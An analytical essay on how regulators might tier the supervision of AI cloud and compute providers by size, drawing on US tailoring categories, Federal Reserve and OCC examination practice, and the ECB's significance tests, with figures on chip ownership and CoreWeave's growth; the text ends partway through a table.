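# Setting the Intensity of Supervision by Firm Size for AI Cloud Providers

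## Continuous and periodic supervision, and the companies that rent out AI computing

Bank supervisors check whether each bank is sound and well run. They have never had enough examiners to watch every bank closely, so they ration their attention. In the United States and in Europe, a standing team follows each of the largest banks all year, while smaller banks get periodic examinations and little contact in between. A government that wanted to oversee the companies running large AI computing facilities in the same way would also have to ration its attention, by deciding which companies get a permanent team, which get an examination every year or two, and which only have to register. A tier is a group of firms that get the same treatment, and a cutoff is the value of a measure, such as total assets or computing capacity, at which stricter treatment begins.

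No country supervises computing companies like this today. The idea is worth considering because the developers of the most capable AI systems mostly rent their chips, and five companies own most AI chips. A supervisor could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing by monitoring only those five, but it would still have to decide what to do about the other companies.

### What supervisors do all year, and what they do on a visit

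Regulation consists of written rules, while supervision relies on examiners' judgment about individual firms, though the same agency often does both. A rule that banks must fund a certain share of their lending with shareholders' money applies to every bank in its class, and anyone can look it up. An examiner reads one bank's loan files, asks its managers why they have lent so much to office developers, and may conclude that the bank is heading for trouble although it has broken no rule. The supervisor sends that conclusion to the bank in confidence, with a list of problems to fix, and can move to formal orders if management does nothing. A government can therefore tier either the strictness of its rules or the intensity of its supervision without changing the other.

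Continuous supervision means that a dedicated team follows one firm all year, often partly on its premises. At a very large bank the team can run to dozens of people. At the start of the year, the team writes a plan that lists the parts of the bank it worries about most. Team members then read board papers, internal audit reports and the bank's own figures on risk and cash, some of which arrive daily. They regularly meet the chief risk officer, the treasurer and the heads of the main businesses, and anyone can ask for another meeting without a special reason. Several times a year part of the team, usually with specialists from headquarters, spends some weeks on a single subject, such as the models the bank uses to price derivatives or its defences against hackers. Supervisors also run the same review at several big banks at once, so they can more easily see which ones lag. Throughout the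 year the team checks whether management has fixed the problems it found the year before. At the end of the cycle, supervisors rate the bank and send a letter to its board.

Periodic supervision consists of examinations at set intervals, with monitoring from reports in between. Some weeks before examining a small bank, the supervisor requests loan files, board minutes, lending policies and the latest audit. A handful of examiners then review the material for a few weeks, partly at the bank and partly from their own desks. They regrade a sample of loans, test whether the money set aside for losses looks adequate, and talk to the bank's managers. They hold a closing meeting with management and later send a written report with a rating, which the directors have to read and answer. The examiners then move on to another bank, and until they return, the supervisor knows the firm mainly through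 its quarterly financial returns. Software screens these for unusual changes, and a bad enough figure can prompt an early examination. In the United States, full examinations are usually 12 or 18 months apart, depending mainly on a bank's size and condition.

The time between examinations matters at least as much as the examinations themselves. A standing team may hear that a bank plans to double one of its businesses and can object within a month. An examiner on an 18-month cycle may not arrive until after the business has doubled.

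Nobody has written a manual for examining computing companies, so what examiners would look at is an open question. By analogy with banks, they might count chips against the company's inventory, test how it checks who its customers are, look at physical and network security, and ask what happens when the power fails. A yearly visit would be enough for some of this, such as the chip count, because a data hall full of chips is hard to hide and slow to move. Customer checks would need to be more frequent, since a new customer can rent an entire site between visits.

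### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers

Hyperscalers are the few companies with the largest data-center fleets, usually Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Google owns the most AI chips among them. It buys some from Nvidia, the leading seller, but most of its capacity comes from the TPU, a processor it designed itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers, including the AI developer Anthropic, and businesses that pay to use Google's Gemini models. The other half goes to the research lab Google DeepMind and to internal uses such as content recommendation, which makes Google the largest user of its own capacity.

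Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also rent out AI chips on a large scale. According to Epoch AI in early 2026, however, Meta had no cloud division and used its fleet for its own models and for choosing the posts and advertisements people see. A law that covered "cloud providers" might therefore exclude one of the five largest fleets in the world, which a law that covered owners of chips would include.

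Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, an American company. Epoch AI lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as other major ones and estimates there are at least dozens more. The business works roughly like this, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. A customer signs a contract for a fixed amount of capacity over several years (about five on average at the end of 2025). The terms are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave borrows against these contracts, buys the chips and installs them in data centers. Its existing facilities are in leased buildings. Its customers are AI developers, large companies and some of the hyperscalers, which are also its main competitors.

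CoreWeave's leases would complicate an examination. Depending on the terms, CoreWeave may not control the backup generators and fuel tanks at a site, and it could have to rely on the landlord to restore power in an outage. To find out how the site copes with a power failure, an examiner might have to question a property company that doesn't rent out computing and wouldn't appear on any list of cloud providers.

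A GPU reseller rents out AI chips that another company owns or operates (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for the type of chip Nvidia makes). Vast.ai, for example, runs a marketplace where owners of machines, from data-center operators to hobbyists, offer spare capacity that customers rent by the hour. A reseller can do business without owning a chip or leasing a building, but it has customer accounts, payment records, and perhaps some knowledge of what customers run. An examiner would learn almost nothing about such a firm from chip counts.

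Very large companies can also be GPU resellers. Microsoft takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes, so it is a reseller for that part of its business. A tier meant for small resellers would therefore need to include size in its definition.

### Who owns the chips

The best public figures on ownership of AI computing capacity come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides by the figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each rated at about 2.3 times an H100, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, so two fleets with the same total of H100-equivalents can perform differently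 on real work.

On this measure, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google alone at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Meta had about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. That leaves about 24 percent, roughly the same share as Google's, for all the neoclouds, SpaceX, state-backed projects outside the United States, national laboratories and ordinary companies that buy their own machines.

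The 71 percent is an estimate, and a few points either way mean little, since Epoch AI's newsletter gave "about two-thirds" for the same five companies. Epoch AI starts from what chip sellers disclose about revenue, then uses analysts' estimates and press reports to divide the chips among buyers. Where it can, it runs a simulation many thousands of times, varying the uncertain quantities, and publishes the middle result with a 90 percent range. That range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's TPUs, but the 71 percent figure comes without a range.

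The figures are also uncertain because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the seller books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The data are also ageing, in an industry whose total capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and at the end of November 2026 its page on the hyperscalers' share still stopped at the end of 2025.

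This uncertainty matters little for the top tier. The same five companies qualify whether the share is 66 or 71 percent, and each is far larger than any neocloud. The uncertainty matters more for smaller providers. Epoch AI puts most neoclouds into a category called "Other" and has no separate estimates for Nebius, Nscale or Lambda, or for the dozens of smaller firms. Any line between firms examined every year or two and firms that only have to register would fall within that group, so a supervisor would probably have to begin by making companies report how much computing capacity they have.

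### How big CoreWeave is

CoreWeave is easier to measure than a privately held neocloud because it is publicly traded and has to publish accounts. It reports its size in electrical power. "Active" power is what its running data centers can draw, and "contracted" power also includes capacity it has signed for but not yet switched on. Its annual report gives about 70 megawatts (MW) of active power at the end of 2023, 360 MW at the end of 2024, and more than 850 MW, across 43 data centers, at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 the figure was 1,500 MW, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). The newest figures, for the end of September, are over 1,700 MW active and over 4,600 MW contracted, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). More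 than 1,300 MW of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

The revenue CoreWeave expects from signed contracts, provided it delivers the capacity, has grown at a similar pace, from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to about $132.5 billion nine months later.

The company doubled in nine months, measured by either active power or orders. An examiner who visited at the end of 2025 and returned a year later would in effect be examining a different company. Few banks grow that fast, and bank supervisors treat very fast growth as a warning sign in itself. Such growth is a reason to doubt that examination intervals designed for banks would suit neoclouds, even those much smaller than the hyperscalers.

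Epoch AI thinks that CoreWeave probably owned less computing capacity at the end of 2025 than any hyperscaler, but more than xAI, the developer that SpaceX has since bought. A rough conversion is consistent with this. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at that date, which Epoch AI translates into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If CoreWeave's mix of chips was similar, its 850 MW came to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 percent of all the capacity sold by then. Google had six or seven times as much as CoreWeave.

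CoreWeave's total assets, the measure that matters most in sorting American banks, also rose rapidly, from $49.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $77.1 billion at the end of June 2026. Much of the money is borrowed. The company's debt stood at $46.9 billion at the end of September, and its interest bill for the quarter, $846 million, was more than double its adjusted operating income. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reported that the company lost $709 million in the quarter and that some of its bonds had recently yielded more than 16 percent, a sign that lenders see real risk. By contrast, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta pay for their data centers out of operating cash, according to Global Data Center Hub.

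A bank examiner would put that debt at the top of the year's plan. A supervisor concerned only with how customers use the chips might give it less weight, but still some, because a failed operator's chips go to someone else.

### Owning, operating and using

A company owns AI chips if it has paid for them and holds title to them, operates them if it runs the machines, and uses them if it trains or runs AI models on them. The operator decides who gets access and can cut a customer off. A single chip can easily have a different company in each role, so a count based on one role is a poor guide to the others. Banks seldom divide these roles so completely, because a loan sits on one balance sheet.

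Users look quite different from owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated what five leading developers had at their disposal for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90 percent range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
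| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic are first and third in this ranking but would barely appear in a ranking of owners. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 38 percent of the world's capacity if 16 million were running at the time, or about half if only 12 million were. A good deal of AI computing therefore goes to customers other than the famous developers, and a supervisor of providers would encounter many of them.

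Some companies with large computing fleets also rent from smaller providers. Meta's fleet is several times the size of CoreWeave's, and Meta is one of CoreWeave's big customers. It signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025), and committed a further $21 billion in March 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Record First Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). Between September and November 2025, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda each announced a contract to supply Microsoft, and Nebius valued its contract at $17.4 billion. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and owns close to 13 percent of the company, according to Fortune (2026).

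Companies also change roles. In 2025 xAI mostly ran its own models in its own data centers in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, all of one data center and part of a second. The first, Colossus 1, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX now also rents capacity to Google. There would have been no reason to include xAI in a register of cloud providers drawn up at the end of 2025.

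It is not always clear which company is using a machine. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on machines that OpenAI does not control, and it is debatable whether OpenAI or Microsoft is using them. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines might raise OpenAI's computing total by about a quarter, and by half at most.

Epoch AI (2026) credits rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it, and credits all of Google's and Amazon's custom chips to those two companies. It assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and some of the capacity it lists under one name belongs partly to outside investors or to the developer of the data center. This is good enough for research, but a law would need a definition that holds up when a company disputes which side of a cutoff it falls on.

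Microsoft rents computing capacity from a neocloud and rents it out again. If the law measures the capacity a firm owns, this capacity counts toward the neocloud's total. If it measures the capacity a firm operates, either company could be considered the operator, so the capacity could be counted twice or, with careful contracts, not at all. The information examiners need would also be split between the two companies. Examiners at the neocloud could count the machines but might find Microsoft listed as the only customer, while examiners at Microsoft could identify the customers but would have to ask someone else for access to the chips.

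## How US regulators sort banks by size

American regulators measure a bank's size mainly by its total assets, which for most banks means the loans it has made and the securities it holds. Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the holding companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks, which include most of the largest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and examines most of the remaining state-chartered banks. A big banking group usually deals with at least two of these agencies, because one supervises the parent company and another supervises the bank it owns.

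Some size cutoffs determine which rules a bank must follow, and others determine how closely examiners watch it. The two kinds are easy to confuse because $100 billion in assets is an important cutoff for both.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act ordered the Federal Reserve to impose stricter requirements, known as enhanced prudential standards, on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and securities the companies could sell quickly). The companies also had to write plans for their own orderly bankruptcy. Every year the Federal Reserve ran a stress test, which estimated how much each company would lose in a hypothetical deep recession.

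The Federal Reserve could apply less strict standards to the smaller companies, but a regional lender with $50 billion in assets was still in the same legal class as JPMorgan Chase, which had about $2 trillion. Congress also wrote the $50 billion threshold into the statute without adjusting it for inflation, so the class would tend to take in more banks every year even if no bank became riskier.

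Congress raised the figure to $250 billion in May 2018, in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Companies with less than $100 billion left the regime immediately. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion were to leave 18 months later, in November 2019, but the Federal Reserve could keep any of the standards for them if it judged that financial stability or a bank's soundness required it. The Fed also had to keep stress-testing these companies, but "periodically" instead of every year. The eight American G-SIBs, banks whose failure could damage the world financial system, stayed under the full regime whatever their size.

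The 2018 law also made an important change for tailoring, the American practice of varying bank rules and supervision with size, complexity and risk. Dodd-Frank said the Federal Reserve "may" differentiate among large companies when it sets these standards, and the 2018 law changed "may" to "shall".

For banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, Congress set minimum requirements and left most of the rest to the Federal Reserve. The Fed could have exempted nearly all of these banks from further requirements, but in October 2019 it kept a lighter set for them in what bankers call the tailoring rule.

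### Categories I to IV

The Federal Reserve's tailoring rule sorts banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories, with the eight G-SIBs in the strictest (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). A bank can fall into Category II or III because of its size alone, or because it has at least $100 billion in assets and scores high on one of four risk indicators.

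| Category | Enters by size | Enters by risk, with at least $100 billion in assets | Can move down after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No asset cutoff; every US G-SIB | No separate route | Losing G-SIB status |
| II | $700 billion | $75 billion of cross-border activity | Four straight quarters below both $700 billion in assets and $75 billion of cross-border activity |
| III | $250 billion | $75 billion of nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Four straight quarters below $250 billion in assets and below $75 billion on all three indicators |
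| IV | $100 billion | No separate route | Four straight quarters below $100 billion in assets |

Cross-border activity is what foreign customers owe the bank plus what the bank owes them. Nonbank assets are those held by subsidiaries that are not banks, such as a stockbroker. Short-term wholesale funding is money borrowed from professional investors for less than a year. The formula gives the most weight to the kinds that lenders can withdraw fastest. Off-balance-sheet exposure consists of commitments that are not yet assets, such as credit lines a customer hasn't drawn on, and some derivatives.

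The $75 billion figure is large for the banks it affects, though using the same figure for every indicator looks arbitrary. It equals 30 percent of the assets of a $250 billion bank and 75 percent of the assets of a $100 billion bank. Northern Trust, a Chicago company that holds securities for big investors, had well under $250 billion in assets when the rule took effect, but it went into Category II because so much of its business crosses borders. That is why the Federal Reserve (2026) writes that banks in Categories III and IV "generally" have between $100 billion and $700 billion.

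The Federal Reserve averages a bank's last four quarters to decide whether it has entered a category. A bank that reports assets of $96 billion, $98 billion, $101 billion and $107 billion averages $100.5 billion, which is above the $100 billion threshold for Category IV, so it enters that category. To leave, it has to report less than $100 billion in each of four consecutive quarters, and a single quarter at $101 billion restarts the count. Making it harder to leave than to enter stops a bank near the threshold from changing category every few months.

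Averaging works well for companies that grow slowly. By the time its four-quarter average reaches a cutoff, a bank growing 5 percent a year will be about 2 percent over. A company that doubles every nine months, as CoreWeave recently did, would be about 37 percent over. A computing supervisor that copied the American method would therefore be late to move the fastest-growing firms into a higher size category, unless it also used the latest quarter's figure or the capacity a company had under contract.

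Banks face stricter requirements with each step up in category. Under the 2019 rule, the Federal Reserve stress-tests banks in Categories I to III every year and those in Category IV every two years. Banks in Categories I and II must also run their own stress tests every year, while Category III banks do so every two years and Category IV banks are exempt.

The liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, applies in full to banks in Categories I and II. Most Category III banks must meet only 85 percent of it. Category IV banks must meet 70 percent if they have at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding and are otherwise exempt. Banks in Categories I and II also send the Federal Reserve detailed liquidity figures every day, while Category IV banks send them monthly.

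A standing team can follow a bank from day to day only if a rule requires the bank to report these figures daily. If a computing regulator appointed permanent teams without also requiring frequent reports, those teams would have to ask for data informally.

### The Federal Reserve's portfolios and the examination cycle

The Federal Reserve supervises firms in groups it calls portfolios. The largest banks are in the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) program.

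| Portfolio | Total assets | Rule category | Usual supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Under $10 billion | None | An examination every 12 or 18 months |
| Regional | $10 billion to $100 billion | None | Examinations spread over the year, leading to an annual rating |
| Large | $100 billion or more, but not a G-SIB | II, III or IV | A dedicated team |
| LISCC | G-SIBs | I | A dedicated team, reviews across firms and central decisions |

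A bank can change category without changing portfolio. One that grows from $200 billion to $300 billion in assets moves from Category IV to Category III and faces stricter rules, but it stays in the large portfolio. A bank that grows from $9 billion to $11 billion gets more attention from examiners but doesn't enter any category. Once it passes $10 billion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also starts to supervise it, and a federal cap on debit-card fees begins to apply. Roughly speaking, continuous supervision by the Federal Reserve starts at $100 billion. CoreWeave, which had $77.1 billion in assets in June 2026, would be in the regional portfolio if it were a bank.

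Nearly all American banks have less than $10 billion in assets, and the interval between examinations matters most for them. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. At a very large bank, the year's separate reviews together satisfy this requirement. State and federal agencies can take turns examining a state-chartered bank. Small banks in good condition can go 18 months between examinations. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced an increase in the asset limit for this longer interval, which has been $6 billion since September 14, up from $3 billion.

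To get the longer interval, a small bank must also have ample capital, and examiners must have graded it 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, both overall and for management. It must not be under a formal enforcement order or have changed hands in the past year. About 188 more banks may qualify under the new limit, fewer than one in twenty of the country's banks. If one of them gets a bad grade, it goes back to yearly examinations whatever its size.

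The limit is set by statute, so the agencies can raise it only after Congress does. Congress has raised it often. The limit was $500 million until December 2015, when Congress doubled it, and the 2018 law took it to $3 billion. It has grown twelvefold in eleven years, while the American economy, in current dollars, has less than doubled. The increases went well beyond inflation because Congress came to accept longer gaps between visits to much bigger banks, provided they passed the other tests.

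Those tests depend on grades, and the grading system may change. Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the House Financial Services Committee in June that federal and state regulators had proposed revising the system, which has had only minor changes since 1979. They want to replace subjective assessments of management with measurable criteria. If they do, some banks could gain or lose the 18-month cycle without any change in their size or conduct.

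Bowman's testimony also suggests that examiners don't always keep to the tiers in practice. Federal Reserve staff had reviewed all outstanding "matters requiring attention", the formal lists of problems that examiners tell a bank to fix. Many concerned procedures or paperwork. In other cases, examiners had seen practices they admired at the largest and most complex banks and expected banks with very different businesses to adopt them. Bowman has been arguing for lighter supervision, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account is plausible. An examiner who has seen how a giant bank does something will probably be less satisfied with how a small one does it. Examiners who learned the job by supervising Google could likewise expect a neocloud to match Google's practices.

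### LISCC and the comptroller's resident examiners

The Federal Reserve set up the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) program in 2010. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each regional Reserve Bank largely ran supervision of the big banks in its district, which made it hard to notice risks that several banks shared. The new program kept the local teams but moved the important decisions to the centre.

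Each firm has a dedicated team of Reserve Bank staff. The New York Reserve Bank supplies most of the teams because most of the firms are in New York, while Richmond covers Bank of America and San Francisco covers Wells Fargo. Other groups work across all the firms on one subject, such as capital, liquidity, or governance and controls. They ask every firm the same questions at about the same time and compare the answers. A committee of senior officials from Washington and the Reserve Banks sets the year's priorities and settles the ratings, so a team that has spent years with one bank doesn't rate it alone.

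Membership once included the insurers AIG and Prudential and, until the end of 2020, the American operations of four foreign banks, among them Deutsche Bank and Barclays. The Federal Reserve then tied membership to Category I, which in practice leaves the eight G-SIBs. The foreign banks, which had greatly reduced their American businesses, moved to the portfolio for large foreign banks. The Federal Reserve identifies G-SIBs using a score in which size is only one part, so the most intensive form of American bank supervision has no asset cutoff.

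The Federal Reserve may have dropped the name LISCC. Its website menu now lists community banks, regional banks, large banks and "Global Systemically Important Banks", but not LISCC. The Federal Reserve may instead have just picked plainer words for the public, and the new label doesn't show that the program has ended.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) relies more on physical presence. It keeps resident examiners in the offices of the largest national banks, and many of them work full-time on a single bank. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, plans the year's work and is the bank's main contact with the OCC. The OCC reassigns examiners-in-charge after about five years to limit the risk that they grow too close to the bank. An examiner-in-charge has more say over a bank's supervision than the head of a LISCC team does, although headquarters reviews the ratings. The OCC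 examines the national bank and the Federal Reserve examines its parent company, so Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase each have both an OCC team and a LISCC team.

Since 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has applied "heightened standards" for risk management and boards of directors to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 it proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. The change would cut the number of institutions covered from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025). Inflation can't account for an increase that large, so the proposal amounts to a different view of which banks need the standards. The proposal concerns only rules, so a national bank with $300 billion in assets could drop out of the heightened standards and still have resident examiners.

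The Federal Reserve plans to change who directs its examiners. Officials in Washington now write the policies, and the 12 regional Reserve Banks carry out and oversee the examinations. On October 6, 2026, Bowman announced that five regions would replace this arrangement, each with one person in charge. The regions will follow state lines (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Reserve Bank employees will still do the examining, but the Reserve Bank presidents will no longer have the same oversight role. Bowman intends to start the new system early in 2027, according to the Chinese business news service 第一财经 (2026, *美联储理事鲍曼：将考虑提高银行资产门槛 计划在明年初启动新的监管系统*).

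Bowman's complaint was about accountability. In the speech, Bowman cited an independent review of the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which found that examiners had spotted risks but acted slowly. 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛* reports that Bowman blamed committees in particular for delaying decisions and letting everyone involved avoid responsibility, and promised to use fewer of them. LISCC depends on committees more than any other portfolio does, so the plan could change it considerably. A committee that compares eight banks may be slow, but a regional head responsible for only two or three will find it harder to see that one has fallen behind the rest.

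### Plans to raise the cutoffs

Bowman also wants to raise the dollar cutoffs and then index them so that they rise automatically with the economy. Bowman told Congress in June that a fixed cutoff gets stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should, so small, low-risk banks that only keep pace with the economy end up under requirements meant for much bigger ones. Bowman's example was Regulation O, which limits what a bank may lend to its own directors and executives. Its dollar limits are several decades old, and Bowman said they now discourage local business people from joining the boards of small banks.

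Bowman favours adjusting the thresholds by nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars. She called this "a simple solution" when speaking to California bankers in January 2026, according to Banking Dive. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, calculated an increase of 41.8 percent since the last update. The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion, and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would be below the line for large banks. By June, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) had named American Express and the American arm of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries.

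Reuters reported a more specific plan on September 25, 2026, citing unnamed people who knew about it. *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a full account in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), says the Federal Reserve was considering raising the $700 billion cutoff to nearly $1 trillion, and the cutoff for some of the requirements that start at $100 billion to nearly $150 billion. It puts the top cutoff at about $960 billion if the cutoff follows nominal GDP. That is a 37 percent rise, while going from $100 billion to $150 billion is a 50 percent rise, so at least one of the figures must involve some rounding or a choice unrelated to GDP.

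The banks nearest to $700 billion are U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist. With a higher cutoff, they could keep growing without having to send daily reports or meet some of the stricter parts of the coming capital rules. Among smaller banks, Western Alliance and Zions could grow past $100 billion without having to meet all the requirements that now start there. Pinnacle Financial Partners, already above $100 billion, might face fewer requirements.

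Banks told Reuters that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year for compliance staff, risk systems, stress testing and reporting. A bank of that size typically earns about $1 billion a year, so the cost is noticeable but seems unlikely on its own to stop a good bank from growing. It could matter more in a merger, since two banks with $60 billion each would pass $100 billion as soon as they combined. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in ten years. James Stevens, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, expects more deals once boards can judge them on their merits instead of on whether they cross a regulatory threshold.

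The Federal Reserve can change the $700 billion tier, which it created itself, and the capital planning, liquidity and reporting requirements it chose to add for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Only Congress can end the stress tests that start at $100 billion or move the $250 billion line for enhanced prudential standards. If the Federal Reserve raised its Category III cutoff to $355 billion, a bank with $300 billion in assets would face a milder version of those standards, but the Federal Reserve would still have to apply some version of them and stress-test the bank every year.

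A bill in Congress would change many of the cutoffs set by statute. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, introduced the TIER Act in December 2025, and a House committee sent it to the full chamber on February 25, 2026, according to the printed text of the U.S. Congress' *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (2025). It would raise many of the dollar figures in banking law to reflect past growth in nominal GDP, then have regulators adjust them every five years. One is the size at which a bank starts paying fees to the Federal Reserve for its own supervision. Congress.wiki's *TIER Act of 2025* notes that fewer banks would then pay, so taxpayers might have to cover more of the cost, or supervisors might have less to spend. A computing regulator funded by fees from the firms in its top tiers would face the same problem whenever a cutoff rose.

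The Federal Reserve had not published a formal proposal by the beginning of December 2026, although some of the people who spoke to Reuters had expected one before the end of the year. In testimony on December 1, Bowman said the agency was still developing it. The plan would update the fixed dollar cutoffs, some of which are four decades old, and index them every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The plan would cover only regulations that the Federal Reserve issues alone. But the 2019 tailoring package included a joint rule with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that ties capital and liquidity requirements to the four categories. The Federal Reserve would presumably need those two agencies to change that rule as well, or a bank could be in one category for stress tests and a different one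 for liquidity.

Stevens welcomes consolidation, but critics of bank mergers argue that it reduces competition and service, hurts consumers and adds risk to the financial system. One banking executive told Reuters that a higher top cutoff would increase competition by helping the next-largest lenders compete with the four biggest consumer banks. Both could be right, since a merger can create a stronger rival to JPMorgan Chase while leaving a town with one fewer bank.

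Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor (not the Andy Barr who introduced the TIER Act), cast the only vote against the capital proposals of March 2026 and called their reductions in capital requirements "unnecessary and unwise". His objection to those reductions shouldn't be read as a judgment on indexing.

Bowman's case is strongest for small banks. A limit on insider loans that nobody has changed in decades is hard to defend, and correcting it poses little danger. The case is weaker at the $700 billion line. None of the four banks near it is small, and Capital One got there partly by buying Discover, a rival card company, in 2025, and that growth has little to do with inflation. A bank also doesn't necessarily become safer because the economy around it has grown, although a failure of a given size may do less damage in a bigger economy.

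Indexing to GDP would be of little use for computing companies. Nominal GDP took about six years to grow by the 42 percent that Risk.net calculated, while the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025.

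## How European supervisors apply proportionality

European banking law follows the principle of proportionality, which holds that rules and supervision should match a firm's size, complexity and risk. The euro area applies it partly by dividing supervision. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the banks that the law calls "significant", while national authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise the "less significant" ones under the ECB's oversight. A bank that becomes significant therefore changes supervisor, whereas an American bank that outgrows its tier usually keeps the same agencies.

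The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) lists 112 significant banking groups, comprising 820 legal entities, and 2,139 less significant banks at the start of 2026. The ECB's annual report on supervision, published in March 2026, puts the second figure at 1,828 because it counts each group once. The less significant banks hold only about 15 percent of banking assets. More than three quarters of them are in Germany and Austria, and many are local savings or cooperative banks.

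The ECB needs 112 permanent teams to cover about 85 percent of euro-area banking assets, while a computing supervisor could cover most of the world's AI computing capacity with five teams.

### Joint supervisory teams

A joint supervisory team of ECB and national authority staff monitors each significant bank all year. The ECB official who leads the team normally comes from a different country than the bank. The team works mostly from the supervisors' own offices, unlike the resident examiners whom the OCC keeps at large American banks. The ECB organises its departments by type of business, according to a February 2026 announcement carried by Mondo Visione. One department covers systemic and international banks, another covers universal and diversified banks, and a third covers specialised banks and less significant banks. A computing supervisor could similarly have separate departments for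 examiners who know neoclouds and those who know hyperscalers.

Separate inspection teams visit the banks. In 2025 they began 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. These produced almost 63 percent of the corrective measures the ECB recorded that year. That figure somewhat overstates how much inspections uncover, because banks requested most of the model investigations to get a model change approved. Still, the ECB evidently finds a lot on site that its permanent teams don't find from their desks.

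The ECB oversees the national authorities more loosely. It writes common guidelines, collects data and compares how different countries treat similar banks. In December 2025, for example, it issued a guideline on how much money small banks should set aside for loans that went bad years ago.

### What makes a bank significant

A bank is classed as significant if it meets any one of five tests. The EU regulation lists them in its part on *Determining the status of a supervised entity as significant or less significant*, and Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* and the Croatian National Bank's *What makes a bank a significant institution?* (2020) give most of the figures for these tests.

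| Test | A bank is significant if |
|---|---|
| Size | Its total assets exceed €30 billion |
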